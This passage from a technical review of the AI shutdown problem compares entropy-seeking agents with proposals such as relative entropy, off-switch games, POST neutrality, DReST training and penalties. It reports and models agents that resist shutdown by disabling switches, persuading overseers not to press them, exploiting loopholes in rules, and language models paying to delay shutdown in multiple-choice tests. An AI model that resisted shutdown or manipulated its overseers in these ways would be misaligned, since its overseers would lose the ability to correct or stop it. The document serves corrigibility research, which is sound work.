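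Goldstein and Robinson take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), giving the agent shutdown as its goal and having it do useful work in exchange for being shut down. An agent that escaped its operators' control and could reach its own off button would press it and stop, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. They respond to Soares and colleagues' objection that the agent would manipulate people into pressing the button by arguing that the problem is not so serious. For the entropy-seeking machine, this goal amounts to a very large bonus for shutdown, and the 35% figure shows the pressure toward manipulation when the bonus is fairly modest.

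### Measuring entropy against a default

A second approach changes the objective so that the machine has nothing to lose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared ordinary action entropy with relative entropy, which measures how far the agent's policy π departs from a default policy π₀ that the designer supplies. The reward for each step is

−Σ π(a | s) ln( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

This is zero when the agent follows the default and negative otherwise. They noted that the optimal value then has the same form as in MOP, except that each available action counts in proportion to its default probability instead of counting as 1:

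V(s) = ln Σ π₀(a | s) exp( γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

Setting V to zero in every state solves the equation, because the exponentials all become 1, the default probabilities add up to 1, and ln 1 = 0. This solution is unique, so every state, including shutdown, has value zero, and the agent is indifferent to being shut down. Substituting these values into the formula for the optimal policy gives π = π₀, so the agent follows the default policy.

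This explains why the relative-entropy agent in the four rooms starved. Its objective did not distinguish a full store of energy from an empty one. In the overseer example, a default that chooses evenly among the five actions disables the switch on 20% of steps, and a default that gives the disabling action zero probability never disables it. The agent is as safe and useful as its default. A designer who could write a default that did useful work and left the switch enabled would not need the rest of the objective.

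The indifference also disappears when a task rewards or penalizes running. Suppose the machine has its own off action, its default policy gives every action equal probability, and a task rewards it with 1 nat for each step it keeps running. The chance of switching off falls from 20% per step to about 1 in 12,000. If the task instead imposes a penalty of 1 nat per running step, the chance rises to 67%. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier design by Martin and colleagues in which the agent similarly tries to shut down as soon as it can. Relative entropy therefore doesn't stop a task reward from making the machine avoid shutdown, although it can slow the machine's response to that reward.

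Adding back state entropy, with β = 1 and an even default, makes the machine in the overseer example disable the switch on only 8% of steps, because uncertainty about whether it will be shut down is its only remaining source of entropy.

### Treating the press as information

The overseer in these examples presses at random. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this leaves out the main reason a machine might have to allow a press, which is that the person may know something the machine doesn't.

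In their game, a robot has a plan worth U to a human, but it is unsure of U. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or wait and let the human decide. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, since the human stops the bad plan. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, so the robot should wait as long as q is below 0.4.

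Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with the human's interests as its goal never does worse by waiting for a rational human to decide whether to switch it off, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad for the human. A robot that is certain of the plan's value should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. They give a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of a person the robot should not obey. They also showed that the robot has no reason to prefer waiting if the human presses the off switch at random, regardless of the plan's value.

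An entropy-seeking agent is certain of its objective. It may be uncertain about the world, though, and then a press could tell it something. Yet if the press is permanent, no information can make it welcome. A state's path entropy is never negative when the agent chooses from a list of actions, so U is never below zero. The formula then reduces to

Δ = −E[ (1 − π(U)) U ]

which can't be positive. The machine treats every permanent shutdown as a mistake or, at best, as making no difference.

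A pause differs from a shutdown. Suppose the machine is next to a closed door and has four safe actions where it is. Behind the door is either a place with eight safe actions (60% chance) or a fall that would destroy the machine (40% chance). The overseer can see through the door. If the fall is there, the overseer presses a switch that pauses the machine for ten steps and leaves it where it started, with the door locked.

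- Going through without asking is worth 0.6 × 20.79 ≈ 12.48 nats.
- Staying put is worth 13.86.
- Letting the overseer decide is worth 12.48 + 0.4 × 4.83 ≈ 14.41, where 4.83 is the value of resuming with four actions after the pause.

The machine does best by deferring to the overseer. If it has a single, irrevocable choice, it defers 56% of the time, stays put 34% of the time and goes through without asking 10% of the time. If the overseer's switch were permanent, deferring would be worth no more than going through without asking. If the overseer errs equally often in both directions, deferring is better than staying put only when the error rate is below about 4.8%.

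Here the machine defers to someone who knows more about the machine's own prospects. If the overseer pressed because the machine would crush somebody on the other side of the door, the press would carry no information about how many actions the machine would have there, and the machine would lose 15.96 nats whenever the far side was safe for it. Thorstad argued in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on risks a terrible outcome, and that many agents would want to comply once they took that into account. An entropy-seeking agent would take it into account only if the terrible outcome also left the agent with fewer paths.

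Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, draws a similar boundary. He argues that an agent with a settled objective has reason to reduce the chance that people will override it, whatever the objective is. "Settled" here means that the agent sees no value in being corrected, either about its goal or about how to pursue it. The machine at the door is settled about its goal but still values correction about how to pursue it, so it keeps the overseer involved. A more capable machine that could see through doors would no longer have that reason to involve the overseer.

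Making the agent uncertain whether path entropy is the right goal could help, if the agent took people's decisions as evidence about what the right goal might be. But then the agent would defer because it aimed to serve people, and path entropy would be only a guess about what they want. Soares and colleagues also doubted designs of this kind, because uncertainty within a formula doesn't help when the formula itself is wrong. An agent told to maximize human satisfaction, but unsure what satisfies people, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

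*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* describes a trade-off in how uncertain the robot should be. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the human is irrational, has less reason to defer, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

### Comparing only futures of equal length

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley looked for the properties of an agent's preferences that lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. He proved that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button pressed or prefers it unpressed will act to get that outcome, that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to get the outcome they prefer. The entropy-seeking machine fits the last result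 well, since it resists its overseer more as γ rises.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), so it can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another but has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a five-step one.

Having no preference differs from the indifference that a bonus creates. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two options will choose the first if it improves even slightly, whereas an agent with what Thornley calls a preferential gap still has no preference, much as a small pay rise may fail to settle a choice between two different careers. Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, implies a condition called Neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never accepts a worse result at each possible run length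 to change how long it is likely to run.

Path entropy can be split in a way that makes this condition easy to apply. If L is the number of steps before shutdown, then

H(path) = H(L) + Σ P(L = ℓ) H(path | L = ℓ), summed over lengths ℓ

The first term is the uncertainty about how long the machine runs. The second is the entropy of its behaviour at each run length, averaged over lengths. A machine with four ordinary actions can reach at most ℓ ln 4 nats in a run of ℓ steps, so the second term rewards longer runs. Dividing the entropy at each length by the maximum for that length removes this reward, because a fully varied run then scores 1 whatever its length.

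The machine described earlier, with its own off action and a horizon of ten steps, can produce sequences of eleven possible lengths, from zero to ten. Ordinary path entropy gives every sequence of actions equal weight, and three quarters of the sequences run for the full ten steps. If the new objective keeps the term H(L), the machine chooses each length with probability 1/11, then chooses evenly among the sequences of that length. This raises its chance of switching off immediately from less than one in a million to 9%.

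Maximizing entropy helps here because it gives the machine a reason to spread its choices over different lifespans. Without the correction, this is not enough. The original machine also chooses its lifespan at random, but that choice has only 1.08 bits of entropy out of a possible 3.46, because longer lives contain many more possible sequences.

The correction doesn't make MOP fully satisfy POST. Thornley defines a preference as a choice the agent would make every time, and there is no choice that a MOP agent makes every time. By that definition, an agent that disables the switch 99.999% of the time still has no preference between disabling it and leaving it alone. Dividing by the maximum also creates indifference rather than a true preferential gap, so if the agent expected to reach full variety in short lives but only 80% of it in long ones, it would have a reason to keep its life short.

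An agent that seeks varied behaviour may disable its shutdown switch even when doing so can't lengthen its life. Suppose an agent will run for exactly ten steps. At each step it can take one of four ordinary actions or, if it hasn't already done so, disable the switch. There are 4¹⁰ sequences that leave the switch alone and 10 × 4⁹ that disable it, so an agent that gives every sequence equal weight disables the switch with probability 10/14, or 71%. Neutrality forbids an agent from sacrificing anything to change the length of its life, but it doesn't cover interference that requires no sacrifice. The designer would have to exclude the disabling action when measuring how varied the agent's behaviour is.

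### Tests of agents trained this way

Training can encourage the same pattern in agents that don't maximize path entropy. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward function called DReST for this purpose. An agent repeats the same task many times, and its reward shrinks whenever it chooses a run length that it has already chosen more often than its even share. With a penalty factor of 0.9, an agent that had chosen the longer of two lengths in all of its first ten runs would earn 59% of the normal reward for another long run and 169% for a short one.

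In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks in small grid worlds and to language models. They scored neutrality as the Shannon entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths, which is H(L) above, and usefulness as the share of the available reward that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. In October 2026 they found that the order of the answer options had caused some of their language-model results, so they reran those experiments with larger models.

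The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that its grid-world agents scored about 0.75 bits out of 1 for neutrality on new tasks, compared with zero for agents given ordinary training. They also scored 11% to 17% higher on the paper's measure of usefulness, perhaps because random choices kept them from overfitting. Four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters scored from 0.65 to 0.88 for neutrality, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary training.

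The more important test was whether the language models would sacrifice quality to avoid an early shutdown. In one prompt, a model writing a summary faced a 65% chance of an early shutdown. It could cut that chance to 25% by spending effort on a script to manage its own running time, but its work would be 2 points worse whenever the shutdown came. A neutral agent should refuse, even though its expected score would rise from 5.10 to 5.50 because later shutdowns allowed better work.

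| Model | Pays to delay shutdown, ordinary training | Pays to delay shutdown, DReST | Same test with a small gain, ordinary training | Same test with a small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models moved in the intended direction, and control prompts suggest that the training did more than make their answers noisier. But on the main test, each model still paid to delay shutdown at least about two thirds of the time. Learning to choose lengths at random only partly taught them not to interfere with shutdown. The tests were also multiple-choice questions, so the models had no real switch to tamper with.

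Thorstad objects that neutral agents have a high safety tax, meaning they give up a lot of usefulness for safety. He describes a grid world in which pressing a button extends an agent's life from two steps to five and lets it collect an extra coin. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, and would do the same if the longer life offered a thousand coins. He compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he is jailed, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The usefulness score misses this loss because it compares each life only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but they have not yet tested that claim.

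Choosing evenly among the eleven possible run lengths gives the entropy-seeking agent 9.33 nats of path entropy over ten steps, about a third less than the maximum of 14.15. Its average run falls from 9.7 steps to 5. If only the overseer could shut it down, the agent would lose much less, because it could not stop early on its own.

A reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* asked whether an agent could get around neutrality by creating other agents. According to the reply, POST alone doesn't guarantee against this, but exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and the agent wouldn't accept any loss to hide what it was doing. Thornley's proposal also aims for less than full corrigibility, since it doesn't require the agent to repair the shutdown button or accept modification.

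### A task, a penalty or a rule beside the entropy

In practice, a designer would probably use path entropy as one part of a larger objective, but adding a task doesn't make the machine accept shutdown. If the task in the overseer example gives a reward of 1 nat for every step the machine runs, the probability that the machine disables the switch rises from 0.66 to 0.85, because a shutdown now takes away its task reward as well as its choices.

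Giving the agent a benevolent goal may not make it accept shutdown either. Clark argues that a goal of human welfare rules out destroying people but not managing the few who can override the agent. If ten overseers act on behalf of a million people, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally, harm confined to the overseers affects only one part in 100,000 of its total. The same reasoning seems to apply to objectives that add up people's options.

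Capping the entropy term limits how much the machine can gain from running. With a lifetime cap of 100 nats, the four-action machine would reach the cap in about 72 steps. Until then it would resist shutdown as before, and afterward only the task would give it a reason to stay on. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* cites a related proposal by Dalrymple (2022) to put a time limit on the whole objective, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain point.

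A penalty for disabling the switch has to outweigh everything the machine would gain by disabling it. To reduce the probability of disabling to one in a million per step, the penalty must be about 19 nats at γ = 0.9 and about 138 nats at γ = 0.99. The penalty also has to cover every way of preventing shutdown. If the machine can persuade the overseer never to press the switch, and the penalty doesn't cover persuasion, the probability of 0.66 moves to that action. Soares and colleagues made this objection to penalties in general, comparing the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

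A hard rule removes the option of disabling the switch, but any loophole in the rule is then worth 5.6 nats to the machine, the difference between its values with and without that option. A rule about outcomes, such as keeping the switch working at all times, would block more ways of avoiding shutdown and would require the machine to repair the switch. The machine could still persuade the overseer not to press it, since that would leave the switch working.

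*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of an assistance game, in which a machine learns human preferences from a person and tries to satisfy them. Each option combines a shutdown instruction with everything else the machine might do, and preferences over either part must not depend on the other. The non-Archimedean utilities in the title rank one value so strictly above another that no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first.

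If obeying the instruction ranked above path entropy in this way, the machine would always shut down when told to. But if the top value were only that its behaviour match the instruction, the machine could satisfy it by preventing the instruction to shut down from ever being given, and path entropy would favour doing so. Not interfering with the instruction would also have to rank above path entropy.

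In all of these combinations, something other than path entropy makes the machine accept shutdown, and path entropy usually makes acceptance less likely. Relative entropy is the exception. Suppose a machine's only other aim is the task with a reward of 1 nat per step, and its default policy disables the switch once in a million steps. A pure reward maximizer would disable the switch at once. With relative entropy, the machine disables it about once in 9,000 steps, and never if the default gives that action zero probability. Relative entropy does protect the switch, but it does so by keeping the machine close to a policy that someone has already made safe.

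The next table sets the proposals against what Soares and colleagues asked for, with the calculated figures for the four-action machine.

| Proposal | Accepts shutdown | Looks after the switch | Doesn't manipulate the overseer | Stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus equal to the value of running | No motive to resist, but disables the switch on 9% of steps by chance | Only by chance, and rarely if repairs take effort | No motive while the bonus is exactly right | Yes if only the overseer can press; otherwise switches itself off on 20% of steps |
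| Entropy relative to a default | Indifferent; does what the default does | Only if the default does | Only if the default doesn't | Only as useful as the default |
| Deference through uncertainty about the world | Accepts some pauses; never gains from permanent shutdown | Only while the overseer's knowledge adds to its paths | Motive remains when presses serve people and not the machine's paths | Yes, if the overseer is reliable and the machine doesn't ask too often |
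| Entropy compared only within each length | No motive to run for longer, but may disable the switch for variety | Not required | Won't pay to change how long it runs; free influence remains open | Loses about a third of its path entropy if it can switch itself off |
| Penalty for disabling the switch | Almost always, if the penalty is large and covers every route | No | No, unless the penalty also covers persuasion | Yes |
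| Hard rule protecting the switch | Yes, while the rule has no loopholes | Yes, if the rule requires a working switch | No; avoiding presses is still worth up to 5.6 nats | Yes, within the rule |
| Obedience ranked above entropy | Yes, once told | Only if that also ranks above entropy | Only if that also ranks above entropy | Yes, until told to stop |
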